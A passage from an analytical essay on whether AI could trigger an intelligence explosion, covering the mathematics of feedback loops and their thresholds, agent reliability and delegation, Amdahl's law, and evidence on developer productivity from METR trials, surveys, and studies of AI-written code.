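At r = 1.2 in the table, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 93 months, at which point efficiency is infinite. In any equation of this form, a loop even slightly above the tipping point reaches infinity at a finite date.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends heavily on the form of the equation. (He uses r for the exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, which also has its tipping point at 1.) If the rate of improvement is some function f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from today's A upward, which adds up the time spent at each level. That total is finite if f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, but infinite if f(A) is A × log A. In the second case, efficiency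 grows doubly exponentially without ever reaching infinity, and its curve looks exponential on an index that follows log A.

Ord describes a case that would produce this function. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A × log A. He later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the same argument in 2003. But Ord concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push the real function outside it. On this argument alone, growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite would be an unusual special case.

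He gets a much stronger result by noting that improvements come in steps, since a company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help build the next one. If each trip round the loop adds A² to the current level, A, then starting from 2 the levels are 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity before the first trip would have finished. With steps, the levels become enormous but stay finite, because only a finite number of trips fit into any period.

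For growth to reach infinity by a given date, the loop would have to complete infinitely many trips before then, so the time per trip, which Ord calls the generation time, would have to shrink quickly. Halving it each time, as in Solomonoff's toy model, is enough. If the nth trip instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit. Ten trips take 35 months and a thousand take 90. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only when the trip times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Even gigantic gains per trip therefore never produce infinity if the trips shorten too slowly, but small and diminishing gains can if the trips shorten quickly enough.

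A minimum trip time changes the r = 1.2 example without moving its tipping point. Suppose each trip doubles efficiency and takes at least three months. The first ten doublings still take 70 months, because each takes more than three months anyway. The eleventh and all later doublings take three months each, so growth becomes exponential, at four times its original rate. By month 93, when the equation without a minimum reaches infinity, efficiency has doubled 17 times and is at least 131,000 times its starting level.

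Ord considers a path like this plausible. Exponential progress at the speed of human research gives way to acceleration as AI shortens each trip around the loop, then to a faster exponential once the trips can't get shorter, and finally to a plateau. He expects trips to have a minimum length because the quickest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI agent can redesign the software around its own model in seconds, but without a better model it would soon run out of useful changes. Better pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks the loops in the same order, where training new models has the shortest delay and building chip factories has the longest.

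The plateau may also start to slow progress long before software reaches it. In the model by Davidson and Houlden, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software can improve no further. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the available doublings. If 30 doublings were available, progress would speed up for the first five and slow down over the other 25.

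### What Ord's argument changes

Ord's correction matters less for forecasts of the next few years than for how people interpret the evidence. He doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite, and most modellers already assume that their equations fail before then. Until trips around the feedback loop can't get any shorter, the continuous and stepwise equations can give similar answers. But if a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the standard equations would imply a date when it becomes infinite. Ord points out that the same pattern, continued indefinitely, never reaches infinity.

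Ord similarly argues that a measured elasticity, or loop strength, above 1 today is evidence for an explosion but cannot establish one, because the outcome also depends on every later stage of the loop. He suggests requiring AI companies to report how long each trip around the loop takes, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. That would help show how close a company is to its minimum trip time, which capability scores alone can't show.

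The choice of scale matters less here than it did for straight and curved lines. Progress can be faster than exponential in algorithmic efficiency and slower than exponential in its logarithm, but if one goes to infinity at a certain date, so does the other. But some measures can become infinite while others stay finite. METR's time horizon could become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, and that model might still be unable to learn from experience or have original ideas.

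Ord published the essay on 28 August 2026, and it seems to have drawn no published reply in its first weeks. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September, do not cite it and still define an intelligence explosion as growth to infinity in finite time. But they test for self-sustaining acceleration, which Ord's argument does not challenge. The closest thing to a reply is an earlier variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, in which AI companies spend part of each efficiency gain on shortening training runs instead of making better models. Davidson and Houlden still found that a year of AI progress could easily be three times as fast as recent years, and possibly more than ten times.

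The assumption that AI can supply all the research labour is more doubtful than the mathematics. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "imagining AI research is just programming" among the mistakes he sees most often. If people still have to choose which experiments to run, faster coding shortens only part of each cycle of the feedback loop.

A loop below the tipping point could still make AI research much faster. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would have made in a decade, but progress would not be accelerating.

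## Look for thresholds on the way

A feedback loop can strengthen suddenly even when the AI models in it improve gradually. A slightly more accurate agent may finish much longer tasks, become worth using for work that people used to do themselves, or take over the last step that required a person. A simple formula describes each effect and helps explain why the jump may be smaller than it looks.

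### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent's chance of finishing is p^n. Setting that to 50 per cent gives the length of task it completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, a task with a 50% chance of success is about 7 steps long at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99, and 693 at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles it.

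*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can seem to slow on short tests while models become able to complete longer tasks. If the error rate halves every year, each year's gain in accuracy is half the size of the last, yet task length grows exponentially. If accuracy instead rose linearly, by a fixed number of percentage points a year, task length would grow faster than exponentially as accuracy approached 100 per cent.

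So far nothing has jumped, but a threshold appears when we look at a job of fixed length. An agent with p = 0.96 has less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing a 100-step job, while one with p = 0.995 has a 61 per cent chance. Getting from one to the other means halving the error rate three times, which takes about a year if the time horizon doubles every four months. Someone who tried agents on that job once a year could see them go from useless to usable between two attempts. But jobs vary in length, so agents become able to do them at different times, and the total amount of work that agents can do grows more smoothly.

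Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate on a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models in two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model's accuracy fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

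Sinha and colleagues also asked stronger models to do many additions in a single reply, and looked for the largest number each could handle with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per addition would be about 99.99 per cent and Claude's about 99.95 per cent, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would explain a fivefold difference. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial, and they regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

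### Whether errors really compound

The formula assumes that a step is equally likely to fail whatever happened before it, and that an agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues' results contradict the first assumption. When they planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models, including larger ones, made more new mistakes at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not make more mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

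Recovering from mistakes has the opposite effect. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine-tenths of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps ruin the task. The length it can manage rises from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes mistakes just as often. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared unsuccessful runs by GPT-4 with runs by a later model and found that the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. An agent that can recover may therefore still improve abruptly, because getting modestly better at catching errors can greatly lengthen the tasks it completes.

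Data on realistic tasks have not settled which effect is stronger. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would then have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. Under this hypothesis, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but METR found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves to METR's data and found that every AI model's failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on.

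Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 10 per cent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 70 per cent chance. The combined failure rate is 40 per cent in the first hour, 25 per cent in the second and 16 per cent in the third. Each task's failure rate stays constant, and the combined rate falls only because most of the hard tasks fail early, leaving a larger share of easy ones.

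Running the same task twice can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, an agent should succeed twice at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task. In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For the five best models in the older of two data sets, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer set, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. A rising rate could also mean that long tasks are harder per minute, rather than that earlier errors cause later ones.

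The uncertainty matters most for work that needs high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99 per cent horizons that differ twentyfold. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to a difference of nearly a year and a half in when an agent is predicted to reach 99 per cent reliability on tasks of a given length. If there is a threshold at that level, we can't tell from METR's data precisely when agents will cross it.

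### When delegation starts to pay

Reliability doesn't have to be high for an agent to be useful. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent completes it with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. Delegating then takes c + (1 − p)T hours on average, which is less than T when

c < p × T

For a four-hour task that takes an hour to check, delegation saves time on average once p exceeds 25 per cent. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* points out that agents work cheaply enough for people to request several versions and throw most away. Each version needs checking, though, so another attempt is worth making only if its own chance of success is still above c/T.

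*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, uses nearly the same sum but adds a small amount for the time the model takes. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from GDPval's figures that review time would limit GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times even if the model never failed. Review must therefore take about 28 per cent of the time an expert needs to do the task, so the break-even success rate is also about 28 per cent. OpenAI had announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but once experts reviewed GPT-5's work and redid what failed, the speed-up was between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

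Use of an agent can jump at the break-even point. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker whose payoff changes in proportion to the share of work delegated. The worker's best choice is then almost always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny improvement in the AI, or in the worker's ability to check it, can switch that choice from nothing to everything. Lijo found a similar switch in an experiment where an AI model reviewed drafts. The model was told how often the drafts contained errors and what errors and checks cost, and it switched between checking nothing and checking everything near the point where the costs broke even. People rarely know those costs so exactly, and may switch less sharply.

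The time saved equals pT − c, so it grows steadily from zero at the break-even point rather than jumping. In the four-hour example, a rise in p from 24 to 26 per cent could move every such task to the agent, but it would only turn an average loss of 2.4 minutes into an average gain of 2.4 minutes. The agent would save an hour per task only when p reached 50 per cent. Different tasks also break even at different levels of reliability. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), which models the choice between an agent and a chat tool, notes that if the cost of failure varies from task to task, the agent may be the better choice for only some of them.

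This helps explain programmers' accounts that coding agents became usable in late 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A time horizon that doubles every three to four months grows only three- or fourfold in that time. Near a break-even point, use can grow that much faster than capability, so the accounts could be accurate without any sudden improvement in the models. But agents save almost no time on the first tasks to pass that point, so the rise in use is weak evidence of how much faster the research went. Some of the rise may also come from agents working longer on each task.

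A later threshold comes when a model makes so few errors that checking takes more time than it saves. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and dealing with an uncaught error takes 600. Checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85 per cent. Here too the ideal checking time shrinks gradually to zero. However, a company would need to audit 352 drafts without finding an error before it could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low. Companies might therefore keep checking long after they could have stopped, and then stop all at once.

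### The last human tasks

Checking is one of several tasks that may remain with people after AI takes over the rest. The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the effect of such leftovers in 1967, for computers that can speed up only part of a program. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does a share f of the work in no time, people still need 100 × (1 − f) hours. The project therefore speeds up by a factor of

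1 / (1 − f)

Automating the first tenth of the work makes the project only 1.11 times as fast. Going from 80 to 90 per cent cuts the remaining work from 20 hours to 10 and doubles the speed-up from 5 to 10. A steady rise in the share automated therefore produces faster-than-exponential growth in speed, with the largest jump when the last human task is automated. If people keep one-tenth of the work, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the other nine-tenths. Optimists and pessimists can both cite Amdahl's law because they disagree about whether f will reach 1.

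The final jump also depends on automated work taking no time. If running the AI and checking its results takes a tenth as long as people took to do the same work, the speed-up becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/10).

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if automated work takes no time | Speed-up if it takes a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
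| 100% | no limit | 10 |

In the right-hand column, automating the last tenth of the work does not quite double the speed.

There is also little reason to expect f to rise steadily to the end. The remaining tasks are likely to be the ones AI does worst, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and experiments take time to run on chips whether a human or an AI designs them. But Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. If programming took almost no effort, a research team might run ten rough experiments instead of spending a week choosing one, which would shrink the human share of the work and raise the limit on the speedup.

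Amdahl's law also shows how steady automation could push a feedback loop past its tipping point. Under the earlier example's assumptions, the loop reaches that point when each ECI point adds about 17 per cent to research effort. Suppose, for illustration, that research needs only labour and that each ECI point automates one more percentage point of that labour. An ECI point would add 2 per cent to research effort with half the work automated, 11 per cent with nine-tenths automated, and 17 per cent with about 93 per cent automated. The loop would then change from fading to accelerating, even if the models improved at a constant rate throughout.

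### Growth spurts

An acceleration that begins this way may turn out to be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In their case of two algorithms, the computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and AI helps to improve only A₂. Imagine a training run that takes 100 days, 10 for the first algorithm and 90 for the second. In each round AI improves the second algorithm by a larger factor than before.

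| Round | Improvement in the second algorithm | Days it still takes | Total days | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 75 | 85 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 50 | 60 | 42% |
| 3 | 2 times | 25 | 35 | 71% |
| 4 | 3 times | 8.3 | 18.3 | 91% |
| 5 | 5 times | 1.7 | 11.7 | 57% |
| 6 | 8 times | 0.2 | 10.2 | 14% |

The overall gains grow for four rounds, and an observer could reasonably conclude that progress was accelerating. The gains then collapse because the other algorithm's 10 days now take up almost all the time, even though AI is improving its own part faster than ever. Training still ends up almost ten times as fast. The spurt would also end if the second algorithm's efficiency reached a natural ceiling.

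The best early sign of a spurt is a fall in the improved part's share of the current running time. At the start, when the second algorithm takes 90 per cent of the time, a 1 per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by about 0.9 per cent. Its share falls to 71 per cent after the third round and 45 per cent after the fourth, while overall gains are still growing. A company that tracked this share would have warning of the stall, unlike an outsider who saw only the overall gains.

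The size of the total gain provides another test. If AI leaves a tenth of the original cost untouched, efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, so a larger gain would prove that this bottleneck had improved too. The kind of research that speeds up could provide evidence sooner. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to verify, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with designing new model architectures. Faster progress on architectures, with staff and chips held constant, would therefore be better evidence of a lasting change than another large cut in running costs.

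## Measure how much more a developer gets done

Coding agents strengthen the feedback loop only if developers get more useful work done with them. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's output, so a developer with an uplift of 2 produces twice as much as they would without AI. Programmers used software to build better software tools for decades before AI could write code, and the record from those decades gives a baseline.

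### Software productivity before AI

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) predicted that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided their work into an essential part, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its pieces fit together, and an accidental part, which is expressing those decisions in a form a computer can run.

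Most of the big gains up to then had come from removing accidental work. Brooks credits high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, because they free programmers from managing the machine's memory and registers. But such gains are limited by how much accidental work is left. Removing all of it would raise productivity tenfold only if it took up nine-tenths of a programmer's time, and Brooks doubted that it did. This is Amdahl's law again, with accidental work as the share that a machine can take over.

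Brooks expected little from AI because the hard part of building software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He had in mind speech recognition and programs that applied experts' rules of thumb. An agent that drafts, tests and revises a design also does some of the essential work, so his limit now applies only to the work people still have to do themselves.

According to *The mythical silver bullet*, Brooks reviewed his prediction in 1995 and judged it correct. The prediction leaves room for a lot of growth, since a tenfold gain in a decade is 26 per cent a year, and he thought that many advances together could eventually produce a gain that large. But he ruled out software productivity doubling every two years, as hardware performance had.

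Records of actual projects suggest much slower growth than 26 per cent. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, by Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, covers about 600 Finnish projects from 1978 to 2003. It measures output in function points, which count what a program does for its users, regardless of the length of the code. Teams averaged 0.177 function points an hour on projects started between 1978 and 1994, and 0.233 on those started between 1997 and 2003. That is a gain of about a third, or 2 per cent a year between the midpoints of the two periods. After allowing for the type of project and business, the researchers found that productivity rose until the early 1990s, fell until about 1997, then improved slowly and levelled off.

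A larger set of records points the other way. *Long Term Trends in Software Development*, from QSM, a company that helps clients estimate software costs, covers more than 10,000 business projects finished since 1980. A typical project in the 1980s delivered over 2.5 times as much new or modified code as one today, for less than twice the effort, which implies that code per hour has fallen by more than a fifth. TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015) also reported a decline, based on an earlier analysis of QSM's data. But these figures leave out reused code, and a modern team may build much of its program from components that other people wrote. Brooks pointed out that when n users share a program, its developers are in effect n times as productive, a gain that code per hour doesn't measure.

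We can estimate programmers' productivity from official price statistics. If software gets cheaper while programmers' wages rise, each programmer is presumably producing more. The price of software that companies write for their own use fell from 109.5 in 1985 to 89.8 in 2023, or half a per cent a year, according to the *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* from FRED, the US Federal Reserve's data service. Software publishers' prices fell faster, by nearly 4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, according to FRED's *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Information*. If wages rose 3 per cent a year and were the only cost, productivity would have doubled about every 20 years on the first index and every 10 on the second.

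The index for companies' own software is partly circular, however, because it depends on how much productivity growth statisticians assume. Fleming (2024) explains in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* that US statisticians build their software price index largely from licence prices and programmers' wages, then adjust it for changes in productivity. By Fleming's own method, which also counts inputs such as cloud computing, software prices fell by 6.4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with the published figure of 2.0 per cent.

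The data are too poor to show whether productivity grew linearly or exponentially. Over 25 years, compound growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies output by 1.64, while adding 2 per cent of the starting level each year multiplies it by 1.5. The data sets differ by far more than the gap between those figures, and two of them conflict on whether productivity rose at all. None of them shows productivity coming close to doubling every two years. Decades of better compilers, languages and libraries produced no detectable acceleration, so the feedback from better tools to still better tools was probably weak while people did all the designing.

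### Randomised trials of coding assistants

Developers gained much more in an early trial of AI assistance. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a test of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The participants had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as they could. Fleming reports that those with Copilot took 55.8 per cent less time, so they were more than twice as fast. But they were all writing a small new program of a familiar kind, so most of the work was accidental in Brooks's sense.

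METR tested AI on developers' ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects where they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent longer).

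Comparing tasks done by the same developers was important in such a small trial. Fleming cites a common belief among researchers that good developers can be almost ten times as productive as poor ones. If the trial had instead split them into two groups of eight, one unusually fast developer could have outweighed any effect of AI.

METR measured the slowdown with tools that are now out of date, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor. By METR's central estimates, Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon 12 times as long. Even at the time, a participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models needed far less guidance, and that it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is more likely to last, because it depends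 on people's judgement as well as the tools.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers returning from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, while the 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new recruits.

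METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because the study missed the developers and tasks that AI would help most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that each take four hours without AI and 10 per cent less with it. A trial that left out the 20-hour task would find a saving of 10 per cent, but the saving on all ten is 39 per cent.

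The trial had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low and are only very weak evidence of how much AI was helping by then.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent depending on the tasks and developers. Reanalysis cannot recover tasks that nobody submitted. To explore how the missing data might affect the result, its author deliberately chose high values and got an overall speed-up of about 20 per cent, but did not offer that as a best guess.

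A better trial would be hard to run. If METR had each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it, nobody could hold back particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part and the results would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would solve the selection problem but bring back the weakness of the Copilot trial.

### What technical workers report

A survey can estimate the gain without taking anyone's AI away. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers, how much AI increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. For speed, they estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median increases ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

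People's answers to two of the questions about value were inconsistent, which is a reason for caution about the results. One question was how long it would take to produce a month's worth of equally valuable work without AI. Another was what fraction of that value the person would have produced without AI, so someone who answered "two months" to the first should have answered "half" to the second.

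The sample was also far from random. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

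Developers in the 2025 trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would lower the survey's range from 1.4–2 to about 0.9–1.3, which could mean almost no gain. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI by that much.

### When three times as fast is not three times as valuable

Even if the survey's respondents remembered perfectly, their answers for speed should be higher than their answers for value. AI changes which tasks people choose, and their estimates of speed depend on which tasks they have in mind.

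METR (2026) works through an example, shown here with a ten-hour day. A software engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and makes changes to a program, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a program change to one hour but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer needs a balance of both, so the value of the day is the square root of (documents × changes). The engineer therefore gets the most value by spending half the day on each.

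| | Documents | Program changes | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 1 | 2.24 |
| With AI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The work the engineer does in a 10-hour day with AI would have taken 30 hours without it, 5 for the documents and 25 for the changes, so the engineer can truthfully report being three times as fast. But the value of a day's work has risen from 2.24 to 5, an uplift of only 2.24. The work the engineer used to do in a day would now take 6 hours instead of 10, an uplift of 1.67.

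Under simple assumptions, the uplift in value always lies between the other two figures. Measuring uplift on the old tasks gives too low a figure because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The figure for the new tasks is too high because people wouldn't have chosen that mix of work without AI. This rule assumes that people know where AI helps them and spend their time accordingly, but the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that they know.

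Where the value falls depends on how well extra program changes make up for missing documents. Cunningham (2025) gives a formula for it:

uplift = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

Here s is the share of time that the affected tasks took before AI, β is how much faster they have become, and ε measures how easily affected tasks and other work can replace each other. In the example, s is 0.5 and β is 5. If the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, ε is 0 and the uplift is 1.67, as Amdahl's law gives. The uplift is 2.24 at ε = 1, where the formula becomes β^s, and 3 at ε = 2. The uplift from the same fivefold speed-up can therefore be nearly twice as large for one developer as for another.

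The gap between speed and value can be much wider when AI makes a new kind of task possible. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, with no help from AI, and 4 hours getting an agent to build an interactive display of her data. Building the display by hand would have taken 84 hours, so the week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, and she is again three times as fast. But if the display is worth only as much to her as 6 hours of her usual work, her week is worth 42 hours of that work instead of 40, an uplift in value of 1.05.

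Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call these "Cadillac tasks" and show that such tasks can inflate the apparent gain without limit. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app at the first attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had never thought the apps worth making before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

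### Counts of code, and how the methods compare

Counting output doesn't rely on people's memories, but it makes the problem of Cadillac tasks worse. Kwa (2026) warns that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. An estimate of uplift from such a count is accurate only if the average line is as useful and concise as before. An agent that writes 200 lines where a person would have written 50 raises the count fourfold without adding anything for users.

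Some researchers therefore estimate how long the work would have taken a person. Epoch AI had AI models do this for the code changes that 41 core contributors made to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, 8 per cent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

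METR (2026) applied a similar method to records of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. Their time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, counting only tasks where they used the agent. Some of the higher figures may come from running several agents at once. METR's researcher thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

The table shows the main results on one scale. For trials that measured time, an uplift of 0.84 means work took 19 per cent longer.

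| Measurement | Tools | Uplift | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial on one exercise | 2023 or earlier | 2.3 | Too high for ordinary work, because the exercise suited the tool |
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | 0.84 | Imprecise, and some suitable tasks were missing |
| METR's second trial | Late 2025 | 1.04 and 1.22 | Too low, because keen users and suitable tasks were missing |
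| METR's survey, value | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Too high, if people still overestimate |
| METR's survey, speed | Early 2026 | 3 | Too high as a measure of value |
| METR's analysis of agent records | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 | Too high, because it covers only tasks done with an agent |

The second trial and the survey's questions about value are the best evidence for early 2026, because their main errors are probably in opposite directions. Together they suggest that a typical developer who used AI became more productive, but less than twice as productive. That range is wide, and it doesn't cover the most enthusiastic users, who were the most likely to avoid the trial. It is also already out of date if time horizons double every four months, since they would have grown nearly threefold between the end of the survey and October 2026.

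The growth rate of uplift matters more for the feedback loop than the level of uplift. The survey's respondents gave median uplift estimates of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. They expect growth to slow, but all three numbers come from one survey, and only the 2026 figure describes the present.

The best models gained about 15 points on the ECI in the year when uplift supposedly rose from 1.3 to 2, so each point added about 3 per cent to the value of the respondents' work. In the earlier example, the loop reached its tipping point when each ECI point added about 17 per cent to research effort. At that rate, uplift would have grown more than tenfold in a year, far more than the respondents reported, even though their answers are probably inflated. But they estimated the value of their own work, and research effort at an AI company also includes work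 that agents do on their own.

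## Follow the gain from written code to finished software

The extra code that developers write with AI must pass through several stages before anyone uses it. Someone must specify what the program should do before a developer or an agent writes the code. The developer saves the code in small steps called commits and bundles them into a pull request, a proposal to change the shared program. Colleagues review the proposal, automated tests check it, and someone merges it. The team then packages merged changes as a release, and users decide whether to install it.

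Three large field studies from 2026 counted output at different points between written code and finished software. Two found that most or all of the gain had disappeared by the end. The third found that output doubled, but it only counted output up to the merge.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

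| Output counted | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks most before review starts, so reviewers can't have caused that drop. Lines of code rose 17-fold but commits rose less than threefold. Agents may write longer code for the same change, and developers may throw much of it away. The gain shrinks again between pull requests and releases, from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold, and the people who review, test and package the code are a more plausible cause there.

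But releases are only a rough measure of finished software. If a team publishes a new version every second Friday and AI doubles its output, it will keep the same schedule and put more changes in each version. The factor of 1.3 could therefore be too low.

Specification may also limit output, although none of the three studies measures it. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35 per cent of the work of developing software. By Amdahl's law, making this work instant would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.33 to 1.54. The technology publisher O'Reilly argues that product decisions, design reviews and compliance were always the real limits on shipping.

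### What happens in review

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University came closer to counting finished features. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), they analysed 300 million work records dating from 2021 to March 2026, from over 700 software companies with more than 700,000 employees in total. The records came from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that Chen and Stratton worked out when each company adopted AI, then compared changes in output across companies that adopted it at different times.

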